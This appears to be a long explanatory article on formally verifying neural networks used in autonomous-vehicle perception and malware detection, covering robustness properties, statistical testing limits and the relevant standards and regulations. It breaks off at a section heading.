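# Verifying the safety of neural networks in autonomous driving and malware detection

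## Two uses of neural networks where testing is not enough

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's answers mostly match the correct ones. Carmakers use neural networks to find vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and security companies use them to sort files into malicious and benign. Engineers usually judge a network by its score on examples they kept out of the tuning, which is good enough for a program that recommends films. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a network gives acceptable answers for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Such proofs would be especially useful in driving and malware detection, where a mistake that almost never happens, or that happens only when someone provokes it, can do serious harm.

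### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is doing 40 mph on a dark street and someone steps off the kerb. The camera records a frame as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network turns the grid into a short description of the surroundings: a pedestrian is a certain distance ahead, slightly to the right. Engineers call this stage perception. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the chain. A controller takes the network's estimate and issues a command, here to brake. The vehicle responds as its weight and tyres allow, and the camera takes the next frame from the car's new position. The controller receives only the estimate, so if the estimate contains no pedestrian, even a faultless controller will keep driving.

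A missed detection can therefore kill people. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that its 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking would save at least 360 lives a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving carmakers' main deadline for meeting it from 2029 to 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports.

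Braking when nothing is in the way is also dangerous, because the driver behind has no reason to expect it. Truckers have complained of systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a curve. Land Line's *NHTSA* also describes a federal investigation, still open, into 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead, some of which came to a complete stop in the travel lane. Carmakers have made false alarms part of their case against the US standard. John Bozzella, who heads their trade association, warned that without substantial changes the standard would make cars on American roads unpredictable and erratic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. He has an interest in saying so, but the trade-off is real, because a system set to brake on weaker evidence will stop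 for more pedestrians and also for more shadows.

### From a download to a verdict

Suppose an office worker downloads a program. Before it runs, a static malware detector judges the file from its contents, without running it. The detector's neural network takes numbers as input, and *Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to turn a file into numbers. One is to compute a list of features, such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs in it, and whether it has a section for debugging. In BODMAS, a public research collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files, the list for each file has 2,381 entries. The other way is to treat the file as a picture, with each byte, a number from 0 to 255, becoming one grey pixel. Either way, the network produces a score for "malicious" and a score for "benign", and the security software blocks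 the file if the "malicious" score is higher.

If the detector misses malware, the malware runs and may steal data or encrypt it for ransom. Robinette and colleagues cite an industry report of ransoms of up to $8 million paid in the United States, and demands of up to $30 million. A false alarm blocks a legitimate program, which a hospital or factory may urgently need. Nearly all files on an ordinary computer are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms blocks many of them. If a company's machines check 100,000 harmless files a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, it blocks 100 files a day, and staff will soon want to switch it off.

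The two chains differ in one way that matters for verification. The car's response changes what its camera records next, whereas the malware detector's verdict does not change the file. A small error in driving can therefore grow from frame to frame or correct itself.

### What a network computes, and what a proof adds

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on examples with known answers. Developers commonly split their data at random, train the network on one part, and measure its accuracy on the other, called the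 test set.

Nobody writes the rules that a neural network learns in training, so there is no line of code for "pedestrian" that a reviewer could read and correct. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that even the developers mostly do not know these rules.

What a reviewer can do is state a property, which is a precise claim about the network's outputs for every input in a stated set. The most common one is local robustness. Take one input x, say a picture that the network classifies correctly, and a small distance ε. The network f is locally robust at x if

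f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

Robinette and colleagues measure distance by the largest change to any single number in the input. In one of their cases, the input is a 64-by-64 picture of a malicious file, and each of the 4,096 pixels may change by up to 2 grey levels out of 255. If only whole grey levels are counted, each pixel has five possible values, and the number of different pictures in the set has 2,863 digits. Testing them all is impossible. They begin by trying 500 at random, because a single wrong answer refutes the property. If all 500 answers are right, they have to attempt a proof.

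A single ReLU unit shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose the unit computes twice its first input minus its second, with the inputs at 0.6 and 0.5. The output is 0.7. If each input may move by up to 0.1, the lowest possible output is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. This proves that the output stays positive for every allowed combination of inputs, without testing each one. The calculation becomes very hard with thousands of connected units, so specialised programs called verifiers do it. Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model* that such guarantees hold only in small regions around individual inputs.

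### What a test score leaves out

Verification is worth the trouble because a good test score can be badly misleading. Pei and colleagues found that a driving network correctly steered left in one road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image.

Pei and colleagues searched for errors deliberately. They took several networks that did the same job, started from an ordinary input, and changed it little by little to make the networks disagree. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is wrong, so no human has to label the image to detect an error. The search also favoured inputs that activated units other inputs had left idle. The share of units that a set of tests activates is called its neuron coverage. For most of their networks, a single random input ran 100% of the program's code, which would count as a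 thorough test of ordinary software, but activated fewer than 10% of the units. They give the example of a network that tells faces from cars but goes wrong when a nose is red. A random test set will usually miss this fault because it will hardly ever include a face with a red nose.

The search found thousands of errors across 15 networks, including driving models and detectors for malicious Android apps and PDF files. On a laptop, it found an average of one error per second. Because it looks for cases where the networks disagree, it misses mistakes that they all make. It is also still a form of testing, so a search that finds no errors does not prove that there are none.

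*DeepXplore* is also an early source for pairing these two uses. Pei and colleagues gave self-driving cars and malware detection as the reason for their work, and in 2018 several of them helped build ReluVal and Neurify, two programs that prove properties of networks.

### How many miles without a death

The rule of three gives a simple estimate of how long a test must be to bound the rate of a rare failure. After n independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To see why, suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal failure in every mile, and the miles are independent. The chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, since with any larger p a clean record of that length would be less likely than that. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives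 n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At the time, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show a rate no worse than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

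The required distance has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives about 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a provisional rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That rate would raise the requirement to about 294 million miles, since the test gets longer as human drivers become safer.

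All this assumes that the cars cause no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until 96 deaths had occurred. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only about 4 million injury-free miles. Researchers can measure injury crashes on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, studied 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports.

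In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list asked why the fleet should have only a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, and the larger fleet would cover 275 million miles in under six months. But a fleet that large would mean the cars were already on sale, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show beforehand.

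By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, almost exactly RAND's distance. But the 3/n bound requires a record with no failures, so whether Waymo has passed RAND's test depends on what counts as a failure. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, was hit by an oncoming car, and died, according to *Data*, an Arizona news article based on the incident report. If that death counts, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the required distance to about 430 million miles. Waymo does not claim to have passed the test. It says it has too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths alone, and it advises against comparing its city driving with a national average.

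Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), agrees with RAND's conclusion but points out that the inference holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many software releases. Strictly, a retrained network is a new function, so those miles are evidence only about the releases that drove them.

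### When someone chooses the input

The same arithmetic gives a more favorable result for a malware detector, because files are easy to test in large numbers. If a detector catches all of 10,000 malicious samples, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This bound holds only if future malware comes from the same distribution as the samples, and attackers have a strong incentive to write malware that does not.

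Suppose one in 10,000 variants of a malicious program would get past the detector. An attacker with a copy of the detector can generate variants and test each one on their own computer. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 30,000 tries give a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker then sends that file to every target, and the detector misses it every time. The detector's average miss rate on past samples, though accurate, does not predict its performance against this attack.

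An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute which small changes to a file lower its "malicious" score fastest. Pei and colleagues found errors in much the same way. Even a small change can be enough. When Robinette and colleagues blended a small fraction of another sample into the picture of a file from a known malware family, the network assigned it to the wrong family. A real attacker also has to keep the altered file working, which rules out many changes but still leaves many possible.

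Verification is difficult for different reasons in the two fields. Few people alter a street to fool a car, but nobody can specify everything the car might see. Mitra and colleagues call the environment hard to characterise, and they think it unrealistic to specify even lane markings in terms of pixels, let alone every image that contains a pedestrian. A proof about small changes to one photograph is exact, but it leaves out nearly everything a car's camera will record. A malware detector's input is much easier to describe because a file is a finite string of bytes in a documented format. An engineer can define a set of changes to a file and prove that none of them gets it past the detector, but an attacker can read the same definition and try a change it doesn't include.

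## What standards, laws and test bodies ask for

A carmaker using a neural network to recognise pedestrians has to deal with several safety standards and, increasingly, with vehicle law. The maker of a malware detector has to deal with general product-security law and the laboratories that publish antivirus rankings. Much of the difference exists because carmakers had detailed rules for safety software long before neural networks, while antivirus companies never had such rules. Anyone verifying a network needs to know these standards, laws and tests because they influence which properties are worth proving and who will accept the proof.

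A standard is a written account of good practice. Companies may ignore it unless a law, contract or customer requires them to follow it.

### ISO 26262 and rules that nobody wrote

The central standard for car electronics is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and rate each one on how often the situation arises, how easily a driver could control it, and how badly people could be hurt. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) explain in *Safely Entering the Deep* that these ratings combine into a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and checking. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to control a hazard, so failing to brake for a pedestrian would probably rate at or near D.

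The required software practices include having people inspect the code and measuring how much of it the tests run. Both make sense for an ordinary program, whose behaviour is written out in its code. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, and its code is the same short routine whether engineers trained it well or fed it mislabelled pictures. Inspectors cannot read the hundreds of millions of weights in a large network. Measuring code coverage does not help either, because full coverage is far too easy to reach, as Pei and colleagues found.

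After a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep neural networks. Their review is old for this field, but ISO's own 2024 document on AI still includes an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

There is also a mismatch in what counts as a failure. A network can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat even when no part has broken and the computer has carried out the network's arithmetic correctly, so an engineer looking for a fault in the usual sense will not find one.

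### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that cannot cope with low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They also have to use road driving and simulation to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Most perception errors fall under this standard, but it contains little guidance on how to train or check a network.

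In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which extends both older standards to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It does not set detailed requirements, on the grounds that uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Instead, it calls for each developer to make an assurance argument, which is a reasoned case, specific to the project, that the AI components are safe enough. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle still do the hazard analysis and give the AI team its safety requirements.

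A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. ISO already lists this one as due for revision.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its main requirement is a safety case, in which the developer states claims about the vehicle's safety and supports them with arguments and evidence. An independent assessor must then examine the case. The standard lists many topics that the case must address, including machine learning, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. After release, the developer must keep measuring whether the assumptions in the case still hold.

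### A stop-sign detector, from the road to the evidence

Hawkins (2025) gives a worked example of such an argument for a single network, which finds stop signs in camera images. BSI, the British standards body, published it as *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*.

In the example, engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable for the vehicle. They divide that by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, so they also work out how many frames need a detection. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road determine how early the detections have to come. Hawkins derives three requirements from this analysis. The network must detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the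 frames where one is within 80 metres, place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and rarely report a sign that is not there.

Networks with very different risks can have the same 95% average. At 40 mph a car covers 80 metres in about 4.5 seconds, which is about 134 frames if the camera takes 30 a second. A network that misses the sign in 5% of those frames still detects it well over a hundred times. But a network that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also averages 95%, and a car relying on it would drive through one stop sign in 20. The false-detection requirement is harder to interpret because it attaches "> 99% per frame" to a detection that should not happen. If it means that the network must report no sign in at least 99% of frames without one, it permits a false detection about every three seconds at the same frame rate, and later stages of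 the system would have to discard nearly all of them.

The developer next translates the requirements into something measurable on a set of images. Hawkins uses mean average precision and requires the network to score at least 0.90. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or draws its boxes in the wrong place. Because one score covers all three vehicle-level requirements, the developer also has to justify that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy each of them.

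The network has to keep that score across a range of conditions: four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three for how much of the sign is hidden, and three for damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations. Some are impossible, but the data must include samples of all the others. The example's data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, or about 1,200 per class, which is too few to have a real image of each sign in every combination. The developers found too few images of heavy rain in particular. They filled the gaps with synthetic images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

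The photographs came from German roads, although the car is meant for British ones. The developers removed signs that do not exist in Britain and checked that the two cameras were comparable. At least one difference remains, because Germans drive on the right and most of their signs stand on that side. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no formula for deciding whether this matters, so the developer has to argue the point to the assessor's satisfaction. Such gaps are common enough that Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, built a framework around the specification's approach to data, including a hazard analysis for what a data set lacks.

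The developers start from a network trained for a self-driving truck, train many candidates, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People who were not involved in development then assemble a separate image set, with extra examples of extreme conditions and of combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.

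Formal verification is used here through DeepCert, a method that measures how much of a realistic disturbance, such as haze, a network tolerates. Hawkins writes that DeepCert supplies both "test and formal verification evidence" and reports that the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

Mean average precision is an average over a set of images, so that result applies only to those images with artificial haze added, not to a new sign in real fog. It also covers only haze, one of the six conditions. DeepCert was introduced as a method for classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, whereas this network also has to locate the sign. The example does not separate what was proved from what was tested. It does show how a limited result can be useful. If a network is reliable only up to a certain density of fog, the AI team has to report that limit to the vehicle's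 engineers, who can forbid the car to drive itself in thicker fog.

### The UN regulation and national law

All of the documents so far are voluntary. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. These systems do all the driving, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions. The rules cover cars whose driver must take over when asked, but not assistance features such as lane keeping.

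The core demand, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, is that the system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to show this in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and is expected to draw on simulation, track tests and road tests. According to UN News (2026), the manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, a recorder for safety-relevant data, and continuous monitoring of the vehicles after sale. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group described the approach to the Forum in March. According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), he explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts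 the Forum.)

The delegates voted on two texts with the same technical content because countries belong to two different treaties. The UN Regulation, under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and a car approved in one of them can be sold in the others. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to write this template into national law, and one that decides against it must tell the Forum why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

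The global rules for self-driving cars were not yet binding when headlines in June reported their adoption. The United Nations (2026) circulated the text on 30 July as draft Regulation 185. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members, or at least 13, object within six months, by 30 January 2027. That is unlikely, because the June vote was unanimous and more than half of the members took part. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, in The Korea Herald, reports the vote.

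A greater difficulty is that the officials who will examine these safety cases have little guidance for those that depend on a neural network. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for an expert group on the subject, noted that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The Forum set up the group, which by June 2026 had a glossary, a list of uses and an unfinished draft. The group asked for time until June 2027 in UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). If both timetables hold, authorities will be able to approve cars under the regulation about five months before they have the reference document. Separate guidance on how to interpret the rules and what evidence they require was also still a draft in the spring, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

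National law varies widely in the meantime:

- **European Union.** Binding rules already exist in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving fully automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon after adoption.
- **United States.** Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and as of May 2026 no federal safety standard for automated driving was in force. NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN template in January. It also tells Congress twice a year how its own rulemaking is going, most recently in NHTSA's *Report to Congress*.
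- **China.** The industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards, with more detailed technical requirements than the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The state news site China.org.cn, in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), describes the drafting as finished and the standard as awaiting approval.
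- **United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the careful and competent human driver as its yardstick, but ministers still have to pass the detailed rules that put it into effect, as Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, notes.
- **Canada.** Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expects the government to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

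Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, and it explicitly mentions inputs that an attacker designs to make a model go wrong. But almost none of the Act's requirements apply directly to motor vehicles, which are on its list of products that already have their own approval law. Carmakers in Europe answer to the vehicle authorities for now, though the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

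### What applies to a malware detector

There appears to be no counterpart to ISO 26262 or ISO/PAS 8800 for the classifier in a malware detector. ISO 26262 is based on IEC 61508, a general standard for hazards from malfunctioning electronic equipment in any industry. A malware detector on an office computer is not normally part of a safety function. If one fails in a hospital, patients may well suffer, but the harm depends on so many other systems and decisions that nobody assigns the detector a safety level. So nobody has to use the possible harm to work out how much malware the detector may miss, as the engineers in BSI's example do for stop signs.

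For malware detection, the closest law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components. It lists software that "searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software" as a class I important product. Manufacturers may assess their own compliance if they fully apply a recognised European standard. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. The main obligations begin in December 2027.

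Those obligations concern the detector's security as software. The manufacturer has to ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give it secure default settings and supply updates. The Act sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. But it defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a reliable way to disguise malware from the classifier arguably fits that definition. It is unclear whether regulators will take that view. If they did, a manufacturer that learned of such a method would have to deal with it as it would with any other vulnerability.

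The AI Act also places few requirements on malware detectors. It classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure such as power or water supply, but a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act) excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A network that screens files for a power company is therefore not high-risk on that ground. Article 15, which explicitly mentions manipulated inputs, does not apply directly to autonomous cars or malware detectors.

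EN 304 223, a standard from the European body ETSI, covers the security of AI systems in general. It sets out 13 principles for developers and operators, from a system's design to its retirement. Developers should consider attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data, and test the system's security before release. A company that makes malware detectors can follow the standard without measuring how large a change to a file its classifier withstands.

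### False alarms and product tests

In practice, customers judge malware detectors by independent tests, and the results are easy to misread because malware is so rare in ordinary use. Suppose that one file in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Those sound like good figures. Out of a million files, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and it flags about 1,000. So it raises about 1,095 alarms, of which 95 are right:

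95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%.

More than nine in ten of the detector's alarms are false. On a test set that is half malware, 99.9% of its alarms would be correct. Research datasets are often much closer to that even split. BODMAS, for example, is about 43% malware.

At least half of the alarms would be right only if the detector flagged no more than 95 of the 999,900 harmless files, or about one in 10,500. By the rule of three, a tester could show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this limit by running it on about 31,500 harmless files without a false alarm. At least nine in ten alarms would be right only if the detector flagged no more than about one harmless file in 95,000, and the same test would then need about 285,000 files. Raising the detection rate would hardly help. A detector that caught every malicious file but still flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would be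 right in only about 9% of its alarms.

The main testing laboratories count false alarms. AV-TEST, in Germany, gives products up to six points each for protection, effect on the computer's speed, and usability, which is mostly measured by false alarms. Its certificate has long required ten of the 18 points and at least one in each category. AV-Comparatives, in Austria, marks products down for too many false alarms. For its business award, it has required a product to block at least 90% of the malware in its tests with no false alarms on common business software. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both testers and vendors, has a standard that requires testers to announce their plans, disclose their methods and let vendors comment on the results. The standard sets no minimum score for products.

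These tests have an advantage over a laboratory study of a classifier, because the testers collect recent malware, and some of its authors will have checked it against popular products before releasing it. But the testers score the whole product. If the neural network misses a file and another layer stops it, for example by recognising what the program does once it runs, the testers still count the file as blocked. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how well the network performs alone, or of how well the product would withstand an attacker who later sets out to get past it specifically.

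### Where a formal proof fits

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks in any field, so it could apply to malware detectors as well as cars. The user first specifies the set of inputs the proof must cover, then the property that should hold for them. This property can be, for example, stability, which is essentially local robustness, or a bound on how much the output can change when the input changes. The standard also describes the main types of proof technique.

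The standard doesn't specify how large the set of inputs should be, which changes belong in it, or how many inputs need a proof before a network counts as robust. A company could prove that a malware detector's score for one file is robust to a tiny change in every feature and correctly report that it had used the standard's methods, even if attackers make completely different kinds of changes.

None of the documents in this section requires a formal proof of a neural network, but several would accept one. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at levels C and D, although its drafters had handwritten code in mind. BSI's example uses DeepCert's results in an ISO/PAS 8800 argument. A safety case under UL 4600 or the UN rules can use any evidence that supports its claims, including a proof, but the assessor has to decide how much of the claim the proof covers. For malware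 detectors, a company currently gets no certificate or product-test points for a proof, so it would have to convince customers of the proof's value directly.

| Document | What it demands | Evidence it accepts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of risks from faults, with stricter practices for worse hazards | Code inspection, tests, coverage, analysis; recommends formal verification at levels C and D | Voluntary |
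| ISO 21448 | Control of harm that occurs without a fault | Analysis of triggering conditions, simulation, track and road tests | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument for the AI parts of a vehicle | Requirements, data analysis, tests; formal verification in BSI's example | Voluntary; due for revision |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for a vehicle without human supervision | Any evidence that supports the claims, with independent assessment | Voluntary |
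| UN Regulation 185 (draft) | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful driver | Safety case, audit, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring | Binding on countries that apply it; objections possible until 30 January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same | The same | Template for national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles before sale | Documentation, audits and tests | Binding in the EU |
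| EU AI Act | Accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI | Technical documentation and conformity assessment | Binding, but reaches vehicles only through vehicle law and exempts AI used solely for cybersecurity from its infrastructure category |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design and updates; no detection rate | Self-assessment under a recognised standard, or outside assessment | Binding; main duties from December 2027 |
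| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security practices over the life of an AI system | Threat analysis and security tests | Voluntary |
| AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives | Enough malware blocked and few false alarms | The laboratory's own test of the whole product | None; commercial certificates and awards |
| AMTSO testing standard | Openness and fairness in the conduct of tests | Published test plans and methods | Voluntary |
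| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A sound procedure for anyone who uses formal methods on a neural network | Formal proof of a stated robustness property | Voluntary |

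## Turning a driving hazard into a property that can be proved

A verifier can only check statements about a network's numerical inputs and outputs, so engineers have to translate a rule like "Do not hit pedestrians" into a goal for the vehicle, then a requirement on perception, then a requirement on the network, and finally a formal property. Most of this is ordinary engineering, but the last step is still an open problem.

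### From the vehicle to the network

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK is meant to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This requirement rules out both missing a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver can still brake, and braking unnecessarily, which the driver has no chance to prevent.

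SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The perception requirement is therefore to recognise every pedestrian for whom the radar reports less than four seconds to collision. SMIRK's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds it is designed for, has a limit of 70 km/h. A car at that speed covers 78 m in four seconds, which is close to the 80 m range used in most of the network's requirements. The network must recognise pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 m, miss no more than 7% within 50 m, and place them within 50 cm of their true position. It may report at most one false pedestrian per 1,000 images. At ten images a second, that would allow one every 100 seconds, but the network only runs when the radar detects something on a collision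 course.

Hawkins derived the requirements for his stop-sign detector from an acceptable number of missed signs. Borg and colleagues took their 93% figure from an example in published guidance and then confirmed in tests that it suited SMIRK. Proving that a network meets such a figure would not show that the figure is strict enough.

### How far ahead the network has to work

The distance at which a car must detect a pedestrian follows from its speed v, the delay t before the brakes take hold, and the deceleration a. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs

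v × t + v² / (2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / 12 ≈ 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 m.

One frame may contain a false detection, so a cautious designer makes the car wait until several frames agree before braking. Waiting for three frames at ten a second takes 0.3 seconds and adds about 4 m to the stopping distance, for a total of 27 m. If the network first detects the pedestrian at 23 m and the car waits for three frames, it hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h.

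At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the same assumptions give a stopping distance of 47 m. This is just inside the 50 m range within which its network may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. On a wet road where the car could brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 63 m to stop, but SMIRK's requirements do not have to cover that case because its design domain allows only clear daytime weather.

### Why a miss rate per frame is not a risk

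Suppose a network processes 10 frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. During five misses in a row, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. But if a single cause affects all five frames, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, the chance is close to 10%. The risk differs by a factor of almost 10,000, even though the network's test score is the same in both cases.

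Real detectors miss objects both briefly and for longer periods. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector finds in one frame, loses in the next and finds again in the one after. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a real pedestrian whom the detector missed in every frame until 2.5 seconds before a possible collision. That would leave 35 m at 50 km/h, which is enough to stop, and 49 m at 70 km/h, which is barely enough. Software that tracks objects over time usually assumes that detections are independent, but *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that detections close together in time are highly correlated.

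SMIRK also requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian no more than once. If misses were independent, this would be stricter than the 7% limit for single frames, because a network with a 7% miss rate would pass in only about 96% of sequences. To reach 99%, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3%. But the rule sets no limit for the other 1% of sequences, so a network could satisfy it and still miss one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame.

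In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how misses in single frames add up to a crash. In their example, a car with a top speed of 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and a network looks for cars in lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) ten times a second. They used physics and simulation to show that a crash requires braking to lapse for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracking software also keeps a car in memory until the network has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. The network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary test frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Using upper bounds on these rates and assuming independence, Salay and colleagues put the chance of 14 misses in one approach, which lasts at most 55 frames, at no more than about one in 10,000.

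Nearly 90% of that figure comes from crowded scenes, even though the network did slightly better in them. The test data contained only 67 crowded frames, so the upper bound on the miss rate in them is 11%. More test data might lower the calculated risk considerably without any change to the network. The current bound on the risk is too weak to show that the car is safe. The example assumes an intersection every 500 m with a stopped car at each one, and the bound would then allow a crash every 5,000 km.

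The independence assumption makes the calculated risk too low. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a network that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame. If the network never recognises one type of car, and one car in 1,000 is of that type, the average miss rate rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But the chance of a crash is at least one in 1,000 per approach, ten times the calculated bound. The tracker cannot prevent this, because it has no record of a car that was never detected.

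### The set of images nobody can write down

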